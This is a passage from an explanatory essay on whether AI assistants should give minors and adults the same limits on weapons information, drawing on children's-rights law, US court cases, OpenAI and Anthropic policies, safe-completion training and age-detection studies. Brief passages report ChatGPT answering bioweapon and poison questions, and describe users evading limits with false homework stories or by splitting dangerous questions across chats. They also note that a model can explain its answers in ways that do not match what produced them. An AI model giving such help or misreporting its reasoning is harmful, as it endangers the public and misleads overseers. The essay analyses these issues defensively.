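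Supporters of equal limits and supporters of stricter limits for children can both cite Article 17. It calls on governments to ensure that children can get information from a range of sources, but also to encourage guidelines that protect them from material that would harm their well-being.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, applied these articles to the internet in its General Comment No. 25 (2021). It says that content controls should keep harmful material from children without otherwise restricting their access to information. Restrictions should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and children should be able to learn the reasons for them in language they understand. A partial answer that includes the reasons for its limits is closer to this standard than an answer stripped of its substance.

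But the committee also wants protection to match children's "evolving capacities", the Convention's term for their growing ability to understand and decide things for themselves. That would allow an assistant to treat a nine-year-old differently from a seventeen-year-old. The committee's position supports children's access to information much more clearly than it supports identical limits at every age. It also fits badly with a single rule for everyone from 13 to 17.

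The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds governments. The UN committee that monitors it says that businesses should respect children's rights and that governments should make sure they do, but the committee's general comments aren't legally binding. A pupil in London couldn't use Article 13, which covers the right to seek and receive information, to make OpenAI answer a homework question. The treaty matters more when a government writes rules for chatbots, because any restriction the government orders has to meet the tests in Article 13.

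### Two Supreme Court cases

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, said that states can protect children from harm but have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". He found no American tradition of keeping violence from children, and pointed out how gruesome *Grimms' Fairy Tales* are. The state's research showed at best a correlation between violent games and small effects on behaviour, and California had not restricted other violent media, such as cartoons.

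*Brown* supports the equal-limits view in one respect, because the court refused to treat violence like sexual material, which states may keep from minors even when adults have a right to it. A law that stopped chatbots from describing trench warfare to teenagers would quickly face a challenge under *Brown*.

*Brown* offers only limited support for this argument because it concerned depictions of violence, not instructions for building weapons. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought that interactive games might affect young people differently from books, and a chatbot is more interactive than anything the court considered. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it is.

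In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), several students sued a Long Island school board that had removed nine books from its libraries, including *Slaughterhouse-Five*, Kurt Vonnegut's novel about the bombing of Dresden. The Supreme Court let their case go to trial by a vote of five to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that a school board may not remove library books simply because it dislikes their ideas, though it may remove books that are educationally unsuitable.

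Brennan's opinion didn't have majority support. Justice Byron White cast the fifth vote for a trial but declined to say what rights the students had. Lower courts have therefore disagreed about how much *Pico* decided. In 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled that readers can't use a right to receive information to challenge the removal of books from a public library, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

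Neither case gives a student a claim against OpenAI, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. It does restrict public schools, so if a school that runs its own chatbot blocked answers about Hiroshima because board members disliked criticism of the bombing, students could cite *Pico*. The school could reply that the chatbot is part of its teaching, where Brennan left boards much more discretion than over library books.

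These legal and professional sources support young people's access to ideas and history, but none establishes that a fifteen-year-old is entitled to practical detail about weapons, or that a company must give it.

### Limits that already ignore age

Some weapons limits are already the same for everyone, and the clearest cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes Universal Usage Standards. According to *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, these standards apply to all users, including people who reach Claude through another company's app. In the text that ConductAtlas reproduces, users may not "synthesize, or otherwise develop, high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons". That rule applies to a fourteen-year-old on a tutoring app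 as well as a retired chemist with a personal account.

Anthropic says it may adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. These exceptions depend on an institution's public role and legal authority, so being 18 isn't enough to get one.

The red-line principles in OpenAI's Model Spec cover every use of its models. Under these principles, the models "should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". Examples include making biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the red lines had not changed.

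The earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), separated rules that could vary with age from rules that couldn't. Root rules, the highest level, applied to every model and every user. System rules, the next level down, could change with the product or with "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)". The ban on detailed steps for making, getting or using CBRN weapons was a root rule. The rule against extreme gore was a system rule, so OpenAI could set it differently for teenagers. The company treated the worst weapons information as equally dangerous whoever received it, but accepted that gore might be more suitable for adults than for children.

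#### The Manhattan Project and bomb design

Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the danger. A ban on the subject of nuclear weapons would have been simpler, but it would have excluded a large part of twentieth-century history. In one of the text's examples, the model should say whether US rules on dangerous pathogens cover the Ebola virus, but refuse to explain how to grow a larger quantity of a dangerous agent from a tiny sample.

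Applied to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, the same distinction works roughly like this:

| What the user asks about | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Why the United States started the project, and whether it should have bombed Hiroshima | Answers fully |
| How splitting one atom can lead to the splitting of many more | Explains the physics at textbook level |
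| Why the project worked with both uranium and plutonium | Explains the history and the general reason |
| The measurements, quantities or assembly of a bomb's parts | Refuses, and offers the history instead |
| How someone could get the material today | Refuses |

The first three rows cover nearly everything in a school history course. The last two are off limits to professors as well, because OpenAI allowed no exception for informational or historical questions. This is a drawback for adults, since a historian of technology may have a good reason to ask about a component that engineers designed in 1944 and will have to use an archive instead.

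Real coursework can involve dangerous weapons information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, used public documents to write a term paper on designing an atomic bomb, and received an A. A chatbot shouldn't help with a paper like that, whether the student is 16 or 21.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, from August 2025, discusses a question about the energy needed to ignite fireworks, which could come from someone planning a July 4th display, a student with a school project, or someone building explosives. OpenAI now trains its models to keep the answer itself within safe limits, so less depends on guessing who is asking. This approach fits the equal-limits view, because an answer that is safe to give all three people is presumably safe to give a teenager.

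A written ban doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons in the summer of 2025, and that it answered. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. If the ban fails, it fails for adults and minors alike, so a supporter of strict answers could argue for a second safeguard for minors.

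But adults may be a greater worry than minors with these weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Trained scientists with laboratories can do much more with such help than a tenth-grader can, so it would make little sense to set a looser rule for the scientists.

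### When age could change the decision

Equal limits would be justified if people of all ages were equally likely to misuse an answer and equally able to handle it, but neither is quite true. Teenagers are probably more impulsive than thirty-year-olds, as defenders of stricter rules for minors say. But crime figures don't support a sharp line at 18. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that from 1980 to 2008, people aged 18 to 24 had the highest rate of homicide offending. A company that based its limits on those figures would have to be strict with a twenty-year-old too, though homicide rates are a rough guide to who would misuse a chatbot's answer.

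The argument can hold even if minors are somewhat more likely than adults to misuse an answer. Suppose a fifteen-year-old is three times as likely as a thirty-year-old to do so. Three times a negligible risk is still negligible, so an assistant can tell the student that a drone responds to radar. An assistant should refuse to give anyone instructions for making a nerve agent, because the danger from adults is already reason enough. The difference in risk matters only where an answer is barely safe enough to give adults. That is most likely at level 4 (choosing, getting or using an ordinary weapon) and perhaps for a few specifications at level 3. These are the levels in dispute, which weakens the case for equal limits.

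An answer can also hurt a user who means no harm. A thirteen-year-old who reads how a homemade rocket motor works may try to make one without the experience to recognise when something is going wrong. A supporter of equal limits would put the same warnings in everyone's answer and withhold the instructions from everyone if warnings weren't enough. This is sensible, but some adults would lose instructions they could have followed safely.

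Whether equal limits help students also depends on where the company sets them. It could treat everyone equally by giving adults the same answers as teenagers, and students would gain nothing. The American Library Association objects to a similar practice, in which library staff avoid buying a book because minors might read it and so keep it from adults too. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that would have left adults "reading only what is fit for children", but that ruling doesn't bind private companies. OpenAI's rule against reconstructing mass attacks, which Constantin reports applies at any age, keeps some historical detail from adults and students alike.

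### Buying a weapon and knowing about one

Critics of equal limits often point out that the law already treats minors differently from adults. The United States sets age limits on gun sales, and Britain bans selling a sixteen-year-old a film rated 18 for violence. These critics argue that if society doesn't trust sixteen-year-olds with a rifle or such a film, a chatbot has no reason to treat them as adults.

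The usual reply is that buying a weapon differs from knowing about one. Laws on gun sales control an object, and a sixteen-year-old who is too young to buy a rifle can still borrow a book that explains how rifles work. Film ratings, like the PG-13 standard that Meta adopted, are about what young people see. American law on bomb-making information also supports the reply. A federal statute from 1999 makes it a crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the learner intends to use it for one. The statute applies regardless of the learner's age.

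The reply works well for levels 1 to 3, where a student learns about weapons without getting any closer to having one. But not every country accepts it, and Britain doesn't in its Online Safety Act.

At level 4 the distinction between buying and knowing becomes less clear, because advice on how to buy a gun is itself knowledge. If a sixteen-year-old asks how to get a handgun, an assistant with the same limits at every age could give the same answer it gives adults, covering the minimum age and the background check at a licensed dealer. That answer would explain to an adult how to buy a handgun lawfully and would also let the teenager know that a dealer can't sell them one.

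If the teenager then asks how to get around the age limit, an assistant can refuse under a rule that applies to everybody. The Anthropic policy that ConductAtlas reproduces bars people from using its products to "illegally acquire weapons", and the same clause would apply to a thirty-year-old with a felony conviction. But what counts as illegal depends partly on the buyer's age, so the assistant still has to consider age when it applies the rule. If a user mentions a tenth-grade class and asks which shop has the best price on a handgun, the assistant has to notice what the class suggests about the user's age to recognize that the purchase would be unlawful.

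## The case for judging each request, with age as one signal

An assistant should not recommend a gun shop to a user who mentions a tenth-grade class, but it has no reason to change its explanation of how rifles changed infantry tactics in the 1860s. Supporters of case-by-case judgement would therefore have the assistant consider a user's probable age in every weapons conversation but change its answer only in some.

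Supporters of this approach would weigh age alongside the level of detail requested, any warning signs, and the user's purpose. Detail counts most because it limits how much harm an answer could do in the wrong hands. A warning sign can make even a harmless-looking answer unwise. The user's purpose mainly helps the assistant choose what to include, since an essay and a debate speech need different facts. A reassuring factor doesn't cancel out a serious concern. Bomb-building instructions are still unacceptable when the user has a good essay topic, and a threat against a named person is still a threat when the user is 45.

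Supporters expect partial answers to replace most refusals, because students rarely ask a question that is dangerous all the way through.

### What Anthropic's constitution says about age

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should normally treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. If there are explicit or implicit signs that the user is a minor, it should lean towards age-appropriate answers. But it should avoid "unfounded assumptions about a user's age" based on indirect or inconclusive information.

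Claude needs this guidance even though its own app is for adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that the app relies on users to report their age truthfully. Other companies also build Claude into their products. Anthropic tells organizations that serve minors to add safeguards such as age verification, so the maker of a tutoring app may know much more about its users than Claude does.

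"I'm in tenth grade" is an explicit sign of age, while bad spelling or an interest in video games is inconclusive. "My tenth-grade class" falls in between, because a teacher could have written it. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the question. An explanation of how a loitering munition finds its target suits both a student and a teacher, so the assistant doesn't need to know which one is asking. If the same person asks where to buy a handgun, the mention of a class is reason enough for caution, because a careful answer would barely inconvenience a teacher.

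The constitution advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group, though it does not define an age-appropriate answer about weapons. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little damage. The general account of loitering munitions is close to the harmless end.

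Anthropic also says that Claude may decline part of a task but shouldn't present a weakened answer as complete. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, although it doesn't always have to explain why. For example, if a student asks about sensors and Claude discusses only ethics, it should at least say that it hasn't answered the question about sensors.

### How OpenAI wants its models to read context

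OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new Spec includes a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the change, the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh how useful the context is against the risk that it is outdated or misread, and keep what a user said separate from its own inferences.

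Someone who asked last month for help with a son's homework has not said they are 13. OpenAI doesn't want the model to treat a one-off request as a permanent preference, so a teacher who once asked for an explanation at a ninth-grade level shouldn't get ninth-grade explanations from then on.

When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. If it says "I've written this for a high-school essay", a military historian can correct it. The model should also answer fully and accurately when people ask how it used context. KIberblick reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. A seventeen-year-old in the teen setting has good reason to wonder about this, and under this principle should get an honest answer.

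According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to stay within fixed safety boundaries and to consider the likely consequences of their actions. The boundaries apply in every context. Within them, the level of caution is a matter of judgement and can vary with the likely consequences.

The previous edition of the Spec, which Mowshowitz found similar to the new one in philosophy and practice, has worked examples of misuse. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) told the model to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should do the calculation, which is ordinary school geometry. But if the person asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. OpenAI reasoned that giving the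 number in the second case would implicitly endorse the plan, even though the number is the same. It also considered it a violation for the model to refuse and then give the number anyway.

The model was also not supposed to decide whether to refuse by asking if the user really intended to build a bomb. OpenAI gave no reason there, but an obvious one is that a dangerous person would deny it.

OpenAI's age-based rules limit the model's judgement in ChatGPT. These rules include the Under-18 Principles and, once they take effect, the October weapons limits. Even if the model judges a sixteen-year-old to be harmless, it can't lift a restriction in the teen setting. People who favour judgement alone would want OpenAI to remove some of those rules.

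### Training a model to give partial answers

A model needs training to give good partial answers. Older safety training taught models to either answer a request or refuse it. This works badly for dual-use questions, where a small change in wording can change the model's response from a complete answer to a refusal.

The safe-completion method that OpenAI described in August 2025 scores the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to reason about the written safety policy before it replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers and receives a numerical reward for each, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely in future. The reward penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity. It gives credit for direct help with the user's request and for indirect help, such as a safe alternative.

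A simplified version shows why this favours partial answers. Suppose a grader scores helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1 and multiplies them to get the reward. With invented scores, three replies to a student who asks how a homemade rocket motor works might compare like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete building instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
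| How thrust works, why amateurs get hurt, and how to join a supervised rocketry club | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The dangerous reply and the empty one both score badly, so training pushes the model towards the third.

OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which it had trained this way, with its earlier model o3. The safe-completion models were safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and when they failed, their failures were less severe. Human and automated evaluators consistently preferred their answers. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. OpenAI was also testing its own method, and it used dual-use prompts in general, not homework questions about weapons.

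The method doesn't determine where the safety limit should be. If a company considers it dangerous to mention that some drones respond to radar, the same training will produce a polite answer that leaves that fact out.

Researchers have since worked on improving refusals themselves. *SafeSteer* (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity as it wrote to move its output towards safe content. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. This could help a student whose request is off limits, but would help less if the model should have answered the request.

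### Three worked answers

The answers below are illustrations of what a supporter of judgement would want, not outputs from a particular model.

#### A history essay on trench tactics

A fifteen-year-old has to explain why so many attacks on the Western Front failed and what had changed by 1918. A good answer starts with the defenders' advantages. Machine guns, artillery and barbed wire could stop men crossing open ground, and reserves arriving by rail often closed a gap before attackers on foot could widen it. Long bombardments also warned the defenders and churned up the ground the attackers had to cross.

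The assistant then explains how armies adapted. Gunners learned to fire a creeping barrage, a curtain of shells that moved forward just ahead of their own infantry. Small groups went around strongpoints instead of attacking them head-on, and tanks crushed the barbed wire. The assistant should also tell the student that historians disagree about how quickly the generals learned, and that more than 19,000 British soldiers were killed on the first day of the Somme. For a younger reader, it might describe the wounds less graphically, but it has no reason to leave out the tactics.

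The assistant doesn't need to withhold anything from this answer, so it has no omissions to mention. A general warning about weapons would only suggest that the student had done something wrong.

Suppose the student asks about the grenades that British soldiers made from jam tins early in the war. The assistant can explain that the army had too few factory-made grenades and that the improvised ones sometimes injured the men who threw them. Whatever the user's age, it should leave out the materials and how soldiers assembled them. It can tell the student, "I've left out how they were made because you don't need that to make your point about shortages."

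If the student pastes in a page from a German wartime manual and asks for a translation, the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec allows the model to provide one. The model may translate or summarize restricted material that a user supplies, because the user already has it, but it may not fill in missing steps or correct mistakes in dangerous instructions.

#### A debate brief on banning autonomous weapons

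A seventeen-year-old has a tournament on Saturday and may have to argue either side. The brief should begin with the definition, because the Red Cross definition covers landmines and some missile defences. A team that proposes to ban everything it covers will have to defend giving those up, so it may prefer a narrower one. The brief then pairs each argument with the best reply:

| For a ban | Against it |
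|---|---|
| Nobody is clearly responsible when a machine picks the wrong target | The commander who activated it is responsible, and courts can punish recklessness |
| Sensors may mistake a civilian for a soldier | Frightened soldiers do too, and better sensors might save civilians |
| Machines could escalate a crisis before leaders have time to talk | Defences against missiles have to react faster than a person can |
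| A treaty can create a stigma that affects even countries outside it | Countries leave treaties when they feel threatened, as Finland and Poland did with the landmine ban |

The debater also needs the result of November's talks in Geneva, and enough detail about sensors and target profiles to answer the other team's questions. Those details go up to level 3. The student is 17 and preparing for a tournament, so a simplified version isn't necessary.

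The assistant needs to take more care with the argument that an enemy could hack these weapons. It can explain that attackers may jam a data link or deceive a sensor, and can point to published cases. It leaves out how to do this to a particular drone and says, "I've covered the kinds of weakness but not how to exploit them. A documented incident will be more persuasive to a judge anyway." The debater can still make the argument and knows what the assistant left out.

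#### A robotics student who asks about a payload

A sixteen-year-old in a robotics club asks an AI assistant over several messages how a drone navigates. The assistant explains how the drone combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and a camera, which any introductory course would cover. Then the student asks how to fit a payload.

A drone's payload is anything it carries. For a student in a robotics club, that is probably a camera or an environmental sensor, though some competitions have students deliver small objects. The assistant should state this assumption and explain that extra weight shortens the flight, that an off-centre load makes the drone harder to control, and that the manufacturer sets a maximum weight. It should also recommend checking the local aviation rules and doing the first test with the club's adviser. It shouldn't warn the student against building a weapon,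 because the student hasn't mentioned one.

The assistant can also ask what the payload weighs, because an engineer needs the weight to give a useful answer. This doesn't break OpenAI's 2025 rule, which was against asking about intent to decide whether to refuse.

If the student then wants to copy the armed drones in news reports from Ukraine, the assistant should stop helping with the fitting. It can still discuss how cheap drones have changed that war, since this is documented history. It might say, "I can't help fit anything meant to burn, explode or injure, but I can help with the camera mount or explain how armies use these drones." The same limit applies to adults, and the student's age matters only to the suggestion about the adviser.

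#### The same student after a warning sign

Suppose instead that the student asks only about a camera, then writes that a classmate, whom they name, humiliated them in front of everyone. They ask whether the drone could reach the field where the classmate trains after school.

The conversation now contains a grievance and a named target. Flight range is ordinary hobby information, and ten minutes earlier the assistant would have discussed it freely. Now it should stop helping with the drone altogether, including the route, the battery and the camera mount. A camera could be a means of stalking even if the student has no thought of a weapon. Here is how the answer changes:

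| | Before the warning sign | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Includes | Weight, balance, flying rules and the club's adviser | Concern about what happened, a question about immediate danger, and people who can help |
| Omits | Nothing the student needs for a camera | All help with the drone, even facts that are easy to find |
| Says about the omission | Nothing, apart from stating that it assumes a camera or sensor | That it won't help with the drone because someone could get hurt |

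The reply should be direct without accusing the student of planning an attack, because many humiliated teenagers say alarming things they never act on. It could say that being humiliated in public is awful, ask whether anyone is in danger right now, and suggest talking today to a parent, the club's adviser or a school counsellor. If the danger seems immediate, it should give the emergency number. OpenAI similarly preferred that a reply to a user who says they want to shoot someone acknowledge the anger and suggest someone to talk to, rather than just say "I can't help with that."

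An adult who wrote the same thing should lose the same help. The student's age mostly changes whom the assistant suggests they turn to.

If the student says it was a joke, the assistant can accept that politely and still decline to discuss the drone. If it really was a joke, the student would lose an evening's help with a robotics project, which seems acceptable. But the assistant shouldn't react to violent words alone. A student who wants to "destroy" a named rival at the regional finals probably just wants to win. A keyword filter could easily flag that message and miss a polite question about when the field is busiest.

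### Even-handedness about wars and weapons

Students also ask about wars on which their classmates or governments disagree. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side. They shouldn't guess which side a user would like to hear. A student who asks for the case for banning autonomous weapons should get a one-sided argument, because that was the request. A student who asks whether governments should ban them should get both sides, even if earlier chats suggest that the student is a pacifist or has a parent in the army.

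In its March 2026 account of its Model Spec, OpenAI explained that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity, so that users can see when a model has stopped being neutral. It also promised never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it had already committed more broadly to the freedom "to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions".

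Anthropic's constitution calls for balanced information on contested questions and neutral language, but not for false balance where the evidence is clear. People disagree about whether the United States was right to bomb Hiroshima, but nobody seriously disputes that the bomb killed tens of thousands of civilians. An assistant can explain the Russian government's stated reasons for its war in Ukraine and how critics answer them, but it should say that Russia invaded. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its forces.

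Withholding technical detail can tilt a debate. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often argue that better sensors could reduce mistakes, so a filter that removes explanations of how the weapons work but leaves the ethics will tend to help supporters of a ban, even if the company has no opinion on it.

Anthropic has a stake in the subject. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government had refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although a court in California had found a parallel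 designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A debater who asks Claude for a brief on this motion is therefore using a product whose maker is in court over a related question. Claude should say so if the dispute comes up or if the debater asks whether Claude is biased. It should also present the government's case properly, including the argument, which the appeals court's majority accepted, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The brief should distinguish between refusing to let the military use one model in a certain way and supporting an international ban. The debater could compare the result with ChatGPT's, but OpenAI has an interest too, because the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025.

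### Different answers to similar questions

Critics object that judgement is inconsistent. Two students at neighbouring desks can ask the same thing in different words and get different answers, and their teacher won't know why.

Some of this variation is deliberate. The two questions about the volume of a bomb deserve different answers because one of them states a plan. Variation is unfair when it depends on something irrelevant, such as a student's name or command of English. A student still learning English might type "how to make drone attack" while writing an essay about how drones attack. An assistant following a fixed rule can misread that question too, but it will misread it the same way for everybody.

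Written guidance can reduce the problem. OpenAI argues that specific rules replace many separate judgement calls with guidance that "reduces variation across similar prompts", and that a model can't work out which values to put first through intelligence alone. Its Spec therefore includes examples of compliant and non-compliant answers, often to prompts near an important boundary. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The robotics student's question about a payload would be a more useful example than another request for a bomb.

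Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. If this contrast is right, the objection applies more strongly to Anthropic, because a model that relies more on its character has fewer written rules to keep its answers consistent.

### False homework stories

Supporters of judgement argue that a user who lies about having an essay due shouldn't gain much. An assistant can safely explain trench tactics without a homework story, and it shouldn't give instructions for building a weapon whatever the story. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be more sceptical of requests to relax its limits than of requests to be more careful. By the same logic, an assistant can readily believe a user who says they are 14, since few adults would gain anything by pretending, but should be slower to rely on a user's claim to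 be 30 when that age would allow a less restricted answer.

The reply is incomplete, because a plausible story does sometimes get a user information they could misuse. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wanted the model to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, but to refuse tips on getting away with shoplifting. It admitted that a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's answer and called this "not ideal", but accepted the risk because almost any knowledge could have a bad use. It also said it could act against the accounts of people who misused the information. This argument may be reasonable for shoplifting, but it is weaker when the danger is an attack on a school. If a student says they are preparing a talk on school safety, the assistant should explain how to report a worrying remark and leave out the weak points in a building's security.

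A patient user can also split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and ask them in separate chats. An assistant that considers only the current request will miss the pattern, and one that can use earlier chats will catch it only if the user stays on the same account. A strict rule for minors would block the parts that are recognizably about weapons, but it would also miss the parts that look like physics homework.

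### Checking judgements from outside

Judgement is harder to test from outside than a fixed rule. A tester first has to decide what the right answer was, and reasonable people may disagree about the robotics student. The tester also may not know what information the assistant had, such as an age estimate or a memory from an earlier chat.

OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that it says is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. A test this broad can reveal that a model ignores a rule, but it probably won't show how the model treats a sixteen-year-old whose questions move gradually from navigation to payloads.

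KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalized an answer, since the Spec requires an honest explanation. But a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what produced the answer, so testers shouldn't rely on it. Company records would be better evidence. If the company logged the age setting, any filter that intervened and any warning sign the system detected, an auditor could, with suitable privacy protections, start with the conversations in which one of these changed the answer.

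## Can an assistant tell that a user is a minor?

A company's records can show which age setting was used for an answer, but not whether it matched the user's actual age. To judge age, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, draw on birthdates users enter, clues in conversations, patterns of use, information from app stores, and selfies or identity documents. Neither company has published an error rate for its detection of minors. The available figures come from press reports and from academic tests that didn't use a chatbot's real customers.

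A detection system can miss a minor, who then gets answers meant for adults, or flag an adult, who then gets answers meant for teenagers. A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so one error rate means little without the other.

### Stated birthdates

Teenagers who give an age under 18 when they sign up for ChatGPT automatically get extra safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). For honest users, a stated age is the best evidence available, and asking for it intrudes little on their privacy.

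A self-declared date of birth is unreliable because nobody checks it. In 2022 the British regulator Ofcom found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had registered as adults. The rate for chatbots could be higher or lower, since children may have different reasons to claim an adult age there. A false date also stays on the account, so a ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to join a service will count as 18 at the age of 15.

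OpenAI's automated age estimate can put a ChatGPT account in the teen setting even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth, according to the company's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

### Clues in the conversation

A student's messages may mention a timetable, an exam or a parent's rule about bedtime. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can use such clues when the user doesn't state their age. They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese about personal problems or studying, and tested their system on 1,665 of them, half from minors and half from adults. To make the adults harder to tell from minors, they included people such as university students and candidates for professional exams.

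A small Google model with a detailed prompt caught 88 percent of the minors, and the full system, which had to support its conclusions with quotations from the conversation, caught 90 percent. The full system made far fewer false alarms. Of the users it flagged, 94 percent were minors, compared with 83 percent for the detailed prompt alone. The test had equal numbers of minors and adults, so the full system must have flagged about 6 percent of the adults and the prompt alone about 18 percent. A safety classifier that the researchers retrained for the task made few false alarms but caught only 53 percent of the minors.

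People find this hard too. Fifty adult readers judged 40 of the conversations, weighted towards difficult ones, and were right 73 percent of the time on average. On the borderline cases they were right 55 percent of the time, little better than chance.

The method probably works less well in real use than in these tests, which used synthetic conversations of several turns. A tenth-grader who asks about loitering munitions may send only one message.

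Writing style is a less reliable sign of age than content. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six AI models three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and sex. The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, and DeepSeek V4 attributed that answer to one of the adults in 90 percent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50 percent and Claude Fable 5 in 8 percent.

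When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, every model did much worse on the teenager's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an acceptable estimate in a third of trials, and three models never came within three years of the correct age. For five of the six models, confident estimates were no more likely to be right than hesitant ones. Adding a sentence saying that people adapt their writing to their audience clearly helped two of the better models but had no detectable effect on the three weakest.

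Lee used only three texts and chose them because they ran against stereotype, so the 90 percent is not a general error rate. But schools teach students to write formally, so a seventeen-year-old debater who asks a careful question about target profiles may well seem older than a history teacher typing on a phone.

Voice doesn't solve the problem either. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three models on recordings of children under 13. Depending on the model and the test, between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the responses to audio put the child over 13. Every model that gave answers put some children aged 5 to 11 over 18, and every model sometimes put the speaker in the same recording both under 13 and over 18.

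During the study, a newer model replaced one of the tested models at the same address. The new model refused nearly every question about age and never gave an age. A company that relied on the old model could have lost its age check without changing anything in its own product. Stewart and colleagues therefore want testers to evaluate the whole system a child uses, not just the model. Their recordings didn't include teenagers, who are the main concern where weapons are involved.

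### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The system uses an account's behaviour over time instead of a single message. The signals OpenAI listed that month included the account's age, usual hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The current help page also lists the general topics a user talks about.

OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gives each signal, and most of them are ambiguous. Heavy use at four o'clock on school days could come from a student doing homework or a teacher preparing the next day's lesson. A new account has hardly any usage history from which to estimate age.

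ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age can change, so an adult who has used the service for months may get an email and a prompt to verify their age.

#### Minors taken for adults

OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect", but it has not published how often the system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. The only figure comes from a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The newspaper reported that the system had at times misidentified minors as adults in roughly 12 percent of cases, and that there were about 100 million underage users a week. If the 12 percent applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week would get an adult's answers.

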